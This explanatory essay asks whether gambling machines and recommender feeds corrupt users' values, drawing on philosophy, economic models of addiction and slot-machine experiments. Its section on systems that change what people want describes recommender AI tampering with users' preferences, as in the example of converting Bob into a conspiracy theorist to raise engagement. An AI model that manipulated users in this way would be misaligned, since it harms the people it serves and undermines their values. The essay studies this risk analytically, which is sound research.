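# Whether designed compulsion in gambling machines, social media and recommender systems corrupts people's values

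## What it means for a product to corrupt someone's values

Slot machines and social media feeds are products whose makers generally earn more the longer people use them. A slot machine takes a bet, spins its reels, may pay out, and is ready for another bet within seconds. A feed is the scrolling column of posts or videos in apps such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Most feeds use a recommender system, software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) lists likes, comments, shares and time spent on an item among the signals this software uses. Together with clicks and return visits, these make up engagement, the measured use of a product.

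Critics accuse designers in both industries of deliberately making their products hard to put down. Designed compulsion means product features that designers choose because they prolong use, and that make it hard for users to stop when they want to. A more serious accusation is that these features corrupt people's values. Value corruption means a change in what a person cares about, or in how strongly those concerns guide their conduct, that the person or nearly all informed observers would reject. Some AI safety researchers worry about value corruption on a much larger scale. A clear existing example would be useful to them, especially one that can be identified without a finished theory of what people ought to value.

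A woman sits down at a slot machine with sixty dollars, meaning to stay an hour, and leaves after four hours and two trips to the cash machine. A man in bed opens a video app at eleven to answer a message and puts the phone down at a quarter to one. Possibly nothing has gone wrong in either case. People also stay late at parties and finish novels at two in the morning, and sometimes they were mistaken to plan on stopping earlier.

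Measuring harm doesn't show whether a product has corrupted someone's values. Researchers use the term problem gambling for gambling that harms the player or other people, and they usually measure it by a questionnaire score. But a player who loses the rent may still think the gamble was worth taking, while a rich retiree who can easily afford her losses may despise the way she spends her days. To know whether a product has corrupted their values, an observer has to know what they think of their own wish to keep using it.

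### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the standard vocabulary for this in a 1971 paper on freedom of the will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as play another spin. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to gamble. Frankfurt called the first-order desire that moves a person to act that person's will, and he called the desire for a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) retells Frankfurt's example of a psychotherapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient, but has no wish to take any. The therapist has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition to be moved to act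 by it.

Frankfurt then compared drug addicts who behave alike. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it. He has a second-order volition to act on the desire not to take it, but he takes it anyway. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that this addict is moved by "a force other than his own". The willing addict has the same craving and could not resist it either, but is glad to have it. Frankfurt also described a wanton addict, who never considers which desire he should act on.

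Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both addicts lack control over what they do, and differ only in whether the act expresses who they are. So we cannot tell whether someone is a willing or unwilling user from how much they use a product, or even from how hard they find it to stop. The casino's records of the woman's four hours would look the same whether she was willing or unwilling.

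Brown applies the point to feeds, concluding that recommender systems that learn from behavior frustrate their users' second-order desires. Such a system registers that the man watched the next video but has no access to his wish that he had not wanted to. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds a psychological reason: behavioral signals, especially when there are very many of them, reflect fast emotional reactions more than considered ones. On both accounts, engagement fails to measure endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire or of how they spend their time and money.

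Endorsement has problems too, because people can also feel estranged from their second-order desires, as the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975. The man in bed may wish that he wanted to read instead, but suspect that this wish is snobbery he picked up from his parents. If he needs a third-order desire to settle whether the wish reflects his values, he may need a fourth to settle the third. The notes from Pomona College include an exercise in which students look for a case where someone would be freer acting on a desire than on the desire about it. Such cases are easy to find. For example, a boy may wish he did not want to dance because his family taught him that dancing is sinful. A wish to want something else is therefore evidence of what a person values, and quite strong evidence when it survives reflection, but it can be wrong.

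### Can values be wrong by their own standard?

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued that even AI systems that sincerely try to help people could corrupt human values. The argument starts from image classifiers, which can do well on photographs like those in their training data but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Attackers can also find adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgments to be free of similar weaknesses.

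Dai described several ways well-meant AI could corrupt people's values. It might give people power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or produce philosophical arguments that are false but extremely persuasive. It might offer new options that are "irresistible to some parts of our motivational systems", such as stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. An AI trying to learn what people like most could also end up, in effect, searching for inputs on which their judgment fails. This last case is the closest to a social media feed. Software that tries item after item and keeps whatever holds attention will find the items people cannot resist, even if nobody intended it to. Dai accepted that new addictions would appear without AI, but expected AI to help invent them faster than people learned to handle them.

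Dai had a separate worry about deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants to change another person's values can easily check whether that person has started doing what the manipulator wanted. A defender has no equally clear test, because manipulation and useful information can look much the same from outside. Viewing time is an example of a goal that a manipulator can easily check.

One researcher replied that people are more robust than image classifiers because they can reason explicitly and notice when a snap judgment is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other but doubted that the check would hold under pressure. Both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want, and sometimes people are so confident in one that they ignore the other.

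Another reader asked what a person's values could be wrong about. A classifier that labels a turtle a rifle is wrong because the picture shows a turtle. But if a person's values are themselves the standard, then whatever the person comes to value is right by that standard, and there is no basis for calling it corrupted. Dai answered with what was openly an intuition, that values make sense over a limited range of situations and give close to random answers outside it, and that it seems perverse to treat those answers as what the person really wants. The reader objected that every basic value is arbitrary, because no further reason stands behind it. Dai replied that some are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

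The cosmic ray example is persuasive, but a slot machine is not much like a cosmic ray. The woman walked in by choice, and she enjoys at least some of what happens there. Dai's answer makes it plausible that values can go wrong, but it gives no criterion for telling when they have.

Another commenter argued that there are only two possibilities. If people can never recognize the situations in which their values misfire, nobody could ever solve the problem. If they can recognize them, as they do with addiction to social media, then only part of their values misfired and the full set was sound all along. The first option leaves out friends and family, who can often see what the person concerned cannot. The second leaves out the harm that continues after a person recognizes the problem. An unwilling addict's judgment is sound, but he is still hooked and his life goes badly.

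Relying on friends and family raises the question of whose judgment counts. A commenter on Dai's argument later wrote that "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement". Suppose that a run of recommended sermons turns a casual churchgoer into a devout one. Her pastor and her atheist brother could agree on every fact about what the feed did and still disagree about whether it did her good. The commenter also noted that the obvious neutral test, asking what people would have valued if the AI had never existed, gets harder to apply as people and AI systems live more closely together.

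### Starting from the verdict

Both difficulties arise for anyone who tries to define corruption in general and then apply the definition. One way to avoid them is to start from particular cases that nearly everyone judges the same way, whatever their moral outlook or reasons, and leave the theory open.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that judges who disagree about liberty and equality can still decide cases together through incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest rationale for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Similarly, people may vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature as such, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

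Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. His best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for the American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others proposed setting sentences by how well they deter, but nobody had the evidence to do that in detail. So the commission gave up on a general theory of punishment and started from the average sentence judges had been handing down, departing from it only for specific, low-level reasons.

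Sunstein also holds that a person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, much as someone can know that bee stings hurt without knowing any physiology. People can then reason by analogy from cases they are sure about to cases they are not. If the worst slot machine designs turned out to be a clear case of value corruption, people could compare a new product with them, and the comparison would carry weight even with people who don't share a moral theory.

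This works only if people agree about particular cases. Sunstein also describes people agreeing on a principle but not on how to apply it. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. "It is wrong to corrupt people's values" is a principle of that sort. The pastor and the atheist would both accept it and could still disagree about the sermons. By contrast, suppose a gambler begs a casino to keep her out, and the casino then lures her back. A Methodist who thinks all gambling is sinful will condemn the casino, and so will a libertarian who thinks adults may gamble away whatever they like, because she had asked to be stopped.

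Agreement can still be mistaken. Sunstein says that incompletely theorized agreements may be unjust. His example, from 1994, is of officials who agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces, and who might all be wrong. Likewise, a consensus against slot machines might partly reflect contempt for the people who play them, and a consensus against feeds might be another case of alarm about a new medium. A widely agreed case is therefore a fixed point only in a limited sense. Anyone whose theory of value contradicts it owes an explanation, and a good enough explanation could unsettle it.

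### Served, overridden or changed

People who argue about heavy use often misunderstand one another because the same four hours at a gambling machine, or late night on a phone, can fit three descriptions. The product may serve the user's values, override them, or change them.

A product serves its user when it gives her what she wants and, on reflection, is content to want. A woman who works two jobs may gamble because she prizes an evening when nobody asks her for anything. Critics of gambling tend to take this possibility less seriously than they should. In *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, Savulescu and Foddy defend a similar view even of drug addicts. They argue that addictive desires are ordinary appetites that happen to be strong, and that outsiders do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. If they are right, regret the next morning is weak evidence of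 what someone values, since people may express it because others expect them to. But their argument is much weaker for someone who goes to real trouble or expense to stop, because that is decent evidence that she values something else more.

A product overrides its user's values when she keeps them but they stop guiding what she does, as with an unwilling addict. The puzzle of how values could be wrong by their own standard hardly arises here, because the user's conduct falls short of a standard she supplies herself. A skeptic can accept this and still say that her values are intact, and so uncorrupted, and that she is just failing to live by them. That disagreement is partly about the word "corrupt". But people have values largely to guide what they do, and hers no longer do that. Irresistible options, which are Dai's own example, also need not change anyone's considered opinions.

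The remaining possibility is a preference shift, a lasting change in what a user wants that is caused by what a system showed them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the mild example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. They divide preferences into four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence) and argue that all of them change over time, partly through the use of technology. The layers help in interpreting evidence, because a product that changes what sort of person someone thinks they are has affected them much more deeply than one that only leaves them craving the next video.

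Parents, schools and friends all change what people want, and many of these changes are welcome. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and doesn't discover that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. The question helped create that desire, but hardly anyone would say it corrupted her. Brown thinks feeds can sometimes help people in the same way, by prompting them to question who they are.

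The painter's approval of her new desire does not by itself distinguish her from a corrupted person, because of a flaw in Frankfurt's account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the mesh problem. Suppose a drug makes an addict willing to take it by damaging his capacity to judge his own desires. He wants the drug and wants to want it, so on Frankfurt's terms he takes it of his own free will. Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept. Rostbøll argues, against Frankfurt, that being satisfied with one's desires is not enough for freedom and that how one came to be satisfied matters too. A person's endorsement is a good guide when a product overrides their values, but it can fail completely when the product changes them, because the change may remove the person's objection along with the old desire. This is why informed observers are needed as well as the person, though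 consulting them reintroduces disagreement between moral outlooks.

One person can fit all three descriptions in turn. The woman may enjoy her first months at the machines, spend the next two years trying to stop, and finally no longer see why she should. Psychologists have some evidence for the final step. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain, and they persist in failing courses of action because of what they have already invested. None of this research shows a slot machine turning an unwilling player into a willing one, but it makes the sequence plausible enough to look for.

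### What the evidence has to answer

It is easiest to reach wide agreement about products that override users' values, because the case rests mostly on the users' own judgment. Lasting change in values is closer to what Dai feared, but it is much harder to show. Both cases require answers to four questions.

1. Does the design itself cause the extra use? Heavy users may be people who would have overdone something else, and a casino or an app may hold people for reasons unrelated to the feature under suspicion. The best evidence compares similar people with and without that feature.
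2. Do users reject that use on reflection? Time spent cannot answer this, and asking them is less simple than it sounds. Kanwal and Tran point to research in which the preferences people express vary with the wording and order of the questions, and with whether they have to choose between options or put a price on them. A complaint counts for more when the person acts on it at some cost.
3. Do their values change, or only their conduct? Someone would have to measure what users care about before and after, and again once the product is gone. If the old priorities take charge again as soon as the machine leaves the bar, the machine was overriding them.
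4. Do people of different outlooks agree in the verdict? A large majority is not enough if its members all think alike, and agreement that a product does harm falls short of agreement that it corrupts anyone's values. The people worth hearing from are those with some reason to defend the product, such as believers in free markets or contented players, and it matters whether they too would condemn it.

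## Models of how engagement can part from what a user values

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether someone can be addicted to a product and still be choosing what is best for them. They mostly argue using mathematical models, and computer scientists have more recently built similar ones for feeds. A model shows what would follow if certain assumptions about how people choose were true. It can therefore show that a product could hold people longer while leaving them worse off, but not that any real casino or app does this. Some of the models below predict much the same behavior and differ only on whether it is good for the person.

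### Addicts who choose well

The account of addiction that is kindest to sellers comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over their lives. In their model, satisfaction at time t depends on three quantities:

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

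Here c is how much of the addictive good the person consumes, y is how much they consume of everything else, and S is a stock that grows when they use the addictive good and decays at a steady rate when they abstain.

With a harmful good, a larger stock of past use makes life worse but can also strengthen the reason to keep using it. Suppose that before a woman took up gambling, an evening at the machines was worth 8 to her and an evening at home was worth 7. After two years of regular play, an evening at the machines is worth 6 and an evening at home is worth 2. Both are worth less to her than before, but the advantage of gambling over staying home has grown from 1 to 4.

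The addict in Becker and Murphy's model foresees this and counts the future damage as part of the good's full price. They call someone potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads that person to use more later. This happens when the person's desire for the good grows by more than its full price. People who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions because they give distant damage little weight. Becker and Murphy apply this very broad definition to gambling, heroin and cigarettes, but also to jogging and religion, which they count as beneficial because past jogging or religious practice makes later life better.

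In the model, a strongly addictive good can have a tipping point. If someone's stock of past use is below that point, their use dwindles to nothing, and if it is above, their use climbs to a high level and stays there. This explains how a divorce or the loss of a job can leave someone hooked after the stress has ended, by pushing them past the tipping point. The model also implies that strong addictions end abruptly or not at all.

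Critics objected that an earlier version of the model portrayed addicts as happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the addictive good. This is a fair answer as far as it goes, because "rational" here means only that the addict is making the best of a bad situation.

The model cannot describe an unwilling addict. The function u never changes, so the woman who used to be nearly indifferent between the casino and home still has the same tastes, and only her stock has changed. She has no reason to ask anyone to stop her tonight, because she is doing what she planned. If all gamblers were like this, a regulator would have no reason to object to a machine just because its design made it more habit-forming, provided that players understood the consequences of playing. The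 model supports taxing addictive goods for the harm users do to others, but not for the harm they do to themselves.

Becker and Murphy cite smoking in the United States after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers as evidence that addicts look ahead. By one estimate they cite, consumption per person was 34 percent lower eleven years later. That is hard to explain if most smokers ignore distant harm. But people can look ahead and still fail to do what they planned.

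### Plans that fail on the night

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), kept most of Becker and Murphy's model and changed how the person weighs the future. At each moment t, their smoker tries to maximize

Uₜ + β(δUₜ₊₁ + δ²Uₜ₊₂ + …)

Each U is the person's satisfaction in one period, and δ measures ordinary patience, discounting each further period by the same proportion. The new element, β, is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of every period except the present. If β were 1, the person would be Becker and Murphy's consistent planner.

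A β only slightly below 1 can reverse a plan. Gruber and Köszegi's calculations use a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1 for monthly decisions. Suppose that a night of gambling in February would bring a woman pleasure worth 95 and then harm worth 100 in March. In January both lie in the future, so she discounts them equally and resolves not to go. In February the pleasure counts in full but the harm counts as only 90, so she goes. Her information and tastes have not changed. This gap between what a person chooses in the moment and what she would choose in advance is a self-control problem.

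If she knows this about herself, she will want a commitment device, which is a restriction on her own later choices. Becker and Murphy's addict would have no use for one. Some real smokers use them. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi cite, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. Other smokers don't foresee the problem. Of the high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of those had quit by then. Economists have since run experiments to estimate the same kind of gap among social media users.

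Gruber and Köszegi also tested whether smokers look ahead, using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet begun to collect. Smoking fell before the taxes took effect, as Becker and Murphy would expect. But a smoker with a β below 1 would also cut down early, and the data were too imprecise to tell the two kinds of smoker apart. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that they have not proved that smokers have a self-control problem.

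However, the right policy depends heavily on which model is correct. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker about $30 in lost life, roughly a hundred times the usual estimates of its cost to other people. They calculate that harms people do to their own future selves, which they call internalities, justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational addiction model does, even with a β of 0.9.

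That result depends on measuring welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, as Gruber and Köszegi do. This standard favors the smoker's resolution in January over the wish to smoke in February. They argue that smokers voting today on a tax that began tomorrow would use these preferences themselves. This seems reasonable, and most people who have broken a resolution would probably agree, but sales figures could not establish it.

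They also doubt that the market will sell people the self-control they want. If one company developed an injection that made smoking painful, another would have good reason to sell the antidote. The same worry applies to gambling, where anyone who earns money from a player's visits loses that income if she keeps her promise to herself to stay away.

### Mistakes people recognize while making them

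The February gambler wants to gamble in February, but Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, point out that some addicts describe what they are doing as a mistake even while they do it. In their view, no economic theory of addiction at the time could account for this.

They propose that a person decides in one of two modes. In the cold mode she considers every option and consequence, including the risk of losing control later. In the hot mode a cue has fixed her attention on the high, much as the smell of a barbecue turns a passerby's thoughts to food, so she uses the substance whatever her preferences are. Past use makes the hot mode more likely because the brain learns to associate more cues with the substance.

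The published version, Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, describes addiction as a ladder. Each use moves a person up a rung, and each period without it moves her down one. For someone on rung s in the middle of the ladder who does not intend to use, the value of her position is

V(s) = u + pb + δ[(1 − p)V(s − 1) + pV(s + 1)]

Here u is what she gets from how she spends her time, p is the chance that a cue triggers use anyway, and b is the immediate payoff if it does. She can't make p zero while standing in a bar, but in the cold mode she can choose a quiet evening with a lower p, or check into a clinic. Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts understand and manage their weaknesses in this way, so the model allows for both foresight and loss of control.

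Bernheim and Rangel find that in some circumstances the best policy is to subsidize an addictive substance even though people use too much of it, and that in the same circumstances a criminal ban may work better than a tax. This is partly because price has no influence on someone in the hot mode, so a tax takes her money without preventing her mistake. If machine gambling worked like this, the location, look and sound of the machines would matter a great deal, and the price of a spin rather less.

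In this model the product clearly overrides its user's values, because the model assumes that what the user does in the hot mode doesn't express a preference. A skeptic could describe the same episode as a very strong desire that soon passes, and it would look identical from outside. Some evidence indirectly supports the role of cues. Vietnam veterans who had been addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts, plausibly because home contained fewer reminders of the drug. The most direct evidence against the skeptic is addicts' own testimony, given while using.

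### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a feed run by a platform that wants its users to be happy but sees only their behavior. The platform assumes that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves more. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling the bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

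Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive system and a reflective one. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call the probability of this the content's moreishness. Otherwise the reflective system, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. They treat the reflective system's preferences as what the person really wants, much as Gruber and Köszegi treat those of the January self.

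A simplified version of the model shows how a feed can get high engagement while serving its users badly. Suppose each item takes time that the user values at 1, and after each item the user continues only on impulse, with probability p. A session then lasts 1/(1 − p) items on average.

Items on feed A are worth 2 each, and p is 0.5. A session lasts 2 items, and each yields a net gain of 1, so a visit is worth +2. Items on feed B are worth 0.5 each, and p is 0.9. A session lasts 10 items, and each yields a net loss of 0.5, so a visit is worth −5. A platform that compared the feeds by session length would choose B, because people watched five times as much of it.

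A user who foresees this will not open feed B. She can't plan to watch one item and leave, because nine times out of ten impulse will lead her to another. She fully controls only whether to start, and staying away is worth 0, which is better than −5. This is why the people who delete an app can be those who used it most. It also means that B's advantage lasts only as long as people keep opening it, and a short test on habitual users might not reveal this.

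Kleinberg and colleagues' own model is less forgiving. They assume that the reflective system has had enough after a while, and that any further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time. For a user who wants exactly one item, the same numbers give sessions of the same length, but a visit to feed A is now worth 0 and a visit to feed B is worth −9.5. The general formulas are:

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

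length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average worth of an item while the user still wants more, W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, and q is the chance after each item that the reflective system wants another. A higher q lengthens the visit because the user is still interested, and it makes the visit more valuable as long as items are worth more than the time they take. A higher p also lengthens the visit, but only by adding items the user doesn't want. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't tell whether it has improved its content or just made it harder to stop consuming. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser extension to reorder the feed using the same data couldn't tell either.

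The table shows what happens to a user with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5 as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (11 if she came) | 0 (−5 if she came) |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.8 raises engagement and so looks like a success. Beyond that point, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The proof assumes that she estimates the value of a visit correctly. A user who wrongly expected to leave after two items would keep coming back at 0.9 and beyond, and the platform would get no signal that something was wrong.

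Content that grips people is often also better, and nothing in the model implies that such content is always bad. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 of added moreishness, with W and q as before. A visit is then worth 2 to the user when p is 0, rises to 3 when p reaches 0.5, and falls to 0 when p is about 0.84. While that value is rising, a platform that pursues engagement also benefits its users. Design features such as autoplay can also benefit users, depending on what plays next.

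Users may also engage with content for reasons other than enjoyment or impulse, so engagement can depart from personal interest even when users are in full control of themselves. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models people who deliberately interact with posts they believe an algorithm is suppressing, so that others will see them. In a survey of 100 platform users, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In the model, these campaigns can improve recommendations for people with unusual tastes. They also benefit a platform that pursues engagement, because it gains as much from a click made in protest as from any other.

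### Systems that change what people want

In all of these models, the person's underlying preferences stay fixed. A recommender system could also increase engagement by changing them. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues warned that learning systems can have hidden incentives to shift the population of users they serve, either by changing people or by driving some of them away. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans call it "user tampering" when a system alters users' opinions to get more engagement from them later.

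*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The paper extends the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to earn reward. Usually a single reward function scores every step. In the paper's version, the score depends on the person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and moods), and the system's actions can change that state.

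In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want them and would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total +100 after three rounds, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up his ratings as he gives them will score highest by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize total reward over time, have roughly this objective. The reward is usually engagement, which comes from each user in whatever state the system has put them in. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which a user's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the changed user yields more reward per step in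 the long run than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the user's preferences.

One remedy, which Krueger and colleagues argued for, is to make systems shortsighted. This would protect Bob, because converting him brings the system no net gain within two steps. But it can backfire, because a shortsighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and makes users distrust the feed only later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

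Users might also protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model opinions as numbers between −1 and 1. Leaving aside the influence of friends, a user who clicks on a recommendation ends up with

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × previous opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

The weights α and β here are unrelated to Gruber and Köszegi's β. Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0, α is 0.4, β is 0.3, and her feed always recommends content at 1. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at about 0.43. If she stops clicking, it drifts back to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's reactive user lowers her chance of clicking whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. They prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her starting point, she eventually almost stops clicking. She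 gives up some enjoyment, but the loss is worth it if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion. The platform earns its reward from clicks, so it would do better if she were passive.

This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that the user is always drawn back toward her original opinion and always remembers exactly what it was. Someone who has come to believe the new opinion has no reason to click less.

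### Which preferences should count?

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that the original opinion is the one to protect. Carroll and colleagues question whether this assumption is justified. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences has to know whether to follow the earlier or the later ones. If it can also influence her, it could soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. She would then be truly satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

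If preferences are fixed, "give users what they want" is a definite instruction, even when it is hard to find out what they want. But a system that can change preferences can satisfy them either by changing what it provides or by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always does.

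They compared eight standards that a designer might use to settle the matter.

| Standard | Whose preferences judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Favors converting Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | Gives even freer rein to manipulation |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can block a change of mind, or leave the later person miserable |
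| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still favor unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Favors clickbait and makes the system less capable |
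| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than having no system | Often allows only inaction |

None of these standards works in every case. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many cases. Even the initial standard, which seems a safe way to respect the person as they were, can go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

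These are toy examples with invented numbers, which Carroll and colleagues present only to prove that each standard can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and exactly how those would change. This makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even with complete knowledge of the user.

The numbers don't determine which influence is objectionable either. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics, told with a different story, can describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the system shows Bob evidence against a prejudice he is fond of. He hates the first article, then changes his mind and is glad of every later one. The scores could be identical to those in the conspiracy case, but most people would judge the two cases differently because of what they know about prejudices and conspiracy theories.

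Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives whose wishes are changing without having a general theory. This resembles Sunstein's point about agreeing on cases before principles. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't directly express what a person thinks about having their preferences changed. For example, Bob can give a conspiracy theory a bad score, but he can't say in advance that he doesn't want to become someone who would give it a good one.

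## Laboratory experiments on slot machine design

Bob and the visitors to feed B are invented, but psychologists can also study real gamblers. Slot machines are fairly easy to copy, so an experimenter can change one feature at a time, decide in advance which spins will win, and build two games that feel different but cost the same to play. Most of this research concerns losing spins that are presented as wins and losing spins that look almost like wins. There is good evidence that losses presented as wins mislead players, but the evidence that near misses keep people playing is much weaker than its reputation.

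### How a slot machine works

The reels on a modern slot machine are a digital animation controlled by a random number generator. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes this program, which runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. When a player places a bet, the machine takes the generator's current value and displays the matching symbols. The player has therefore won or lost before the reels slow down. Practice can't improve her chances, and a long losing run doesn't mean that a win is due.

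Some slot machines have a stop button, which ends the animation early but has no effect on the result. *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Larche and colleagues, 2017) tested 132 gamblers from an Ontario casino and found that 13.6 percent held false beliefs about the button, although Ontario's machines carry signs explaining that it only affects speed. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny, in which most players thought the button influenced where the reels stopped, and people chose to play twice as many spins when they had one. This is unusually direct evidence that a feature increases play, but the button also makes each spin shorter, so twice as many spins need not mean twice as long at the machine.

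The payback percentage is the share of all stakes that a machine returns to players over the long run. Manufacturers typically set it between 85 and 98 percent. Suppose a woman bets 20 cents a spin on a machine with a payback of 92.4 percent, and makes 600 spins in an hour. She stakes $120 and gets back $110.88 on average, so the hour costs her $9.12. It would cost $18 on an 85 percent machine and $2.40 on a 98 percent machine.

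She doesn't need to bring $120, because she bets her winnings again. With a 92.4 percent payback rate, $60 would last about six and a half hours on average at 20 cents a spin, or about an hour and twenty minutes at a dollar a spin. Luck can make any single evening much better or worse, but over time her losses depend on how much she bets per spin, how fast she plays and how long she stays. At low stakes, an hour at a machine can cost less than an hour of many other kinds of entertainment.

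The wins also arrive unpredictably. Psychologists often say that slot machines pay on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning that a reward comes after a varying number of responses with a fixed average. The more exact term is random-ratio, because each spin has the same chance of winning whatever happened before. After rewards stop, people and animals that were rewarded only some of the time keep trying for longer than those that were rewarded every time. This makes sense because someone used to constant rewards notices immediately when one fails to come, while a slot player has sat through many losing runs that ended in a win. Unpredictable rewards also occur outside gambling, for example in fishing, which few people regard as designed compulsion.

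### Losses that sound like wins

Older machines had a single payline, the row on which symbols had to match. Newer ones let players bet on twenty or more lines at once, many of them zigzags across the screen. Suppose a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 15 cents. She has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays winning sounds and animations. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. It doesn't occur when she bets on only one line, because then a spin returns either nothing or more than the stake.

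Mike Dixon's laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada has done much of the research on these outcomes. In 2010 his group measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of arousal, while novices played a commercial machine. Skin conductance rose as much after disguised losses as after real wins. A 2014 study measured how long players waited before the next spin, since people usually pause after winning. The most informative comparison involved a 2-cent payout, which is a gain of 1 cent on a 1-cent bet on one line and a loss of 18 cents on a 20-cent bet on 20 lines. Players paused for about the same time in both cases, and longer than they did after ordinary losses.

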